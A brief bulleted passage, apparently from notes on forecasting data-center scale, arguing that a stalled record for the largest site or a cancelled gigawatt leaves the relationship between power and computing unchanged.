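- The record for the largest site may stand still for a while. If power and computing pause together, the relationship between them hasn't changed.
- A company may cancel a planned gigawatt. That lowers the forecast for both power and computing, and says nothing about the computing the site would have provided.
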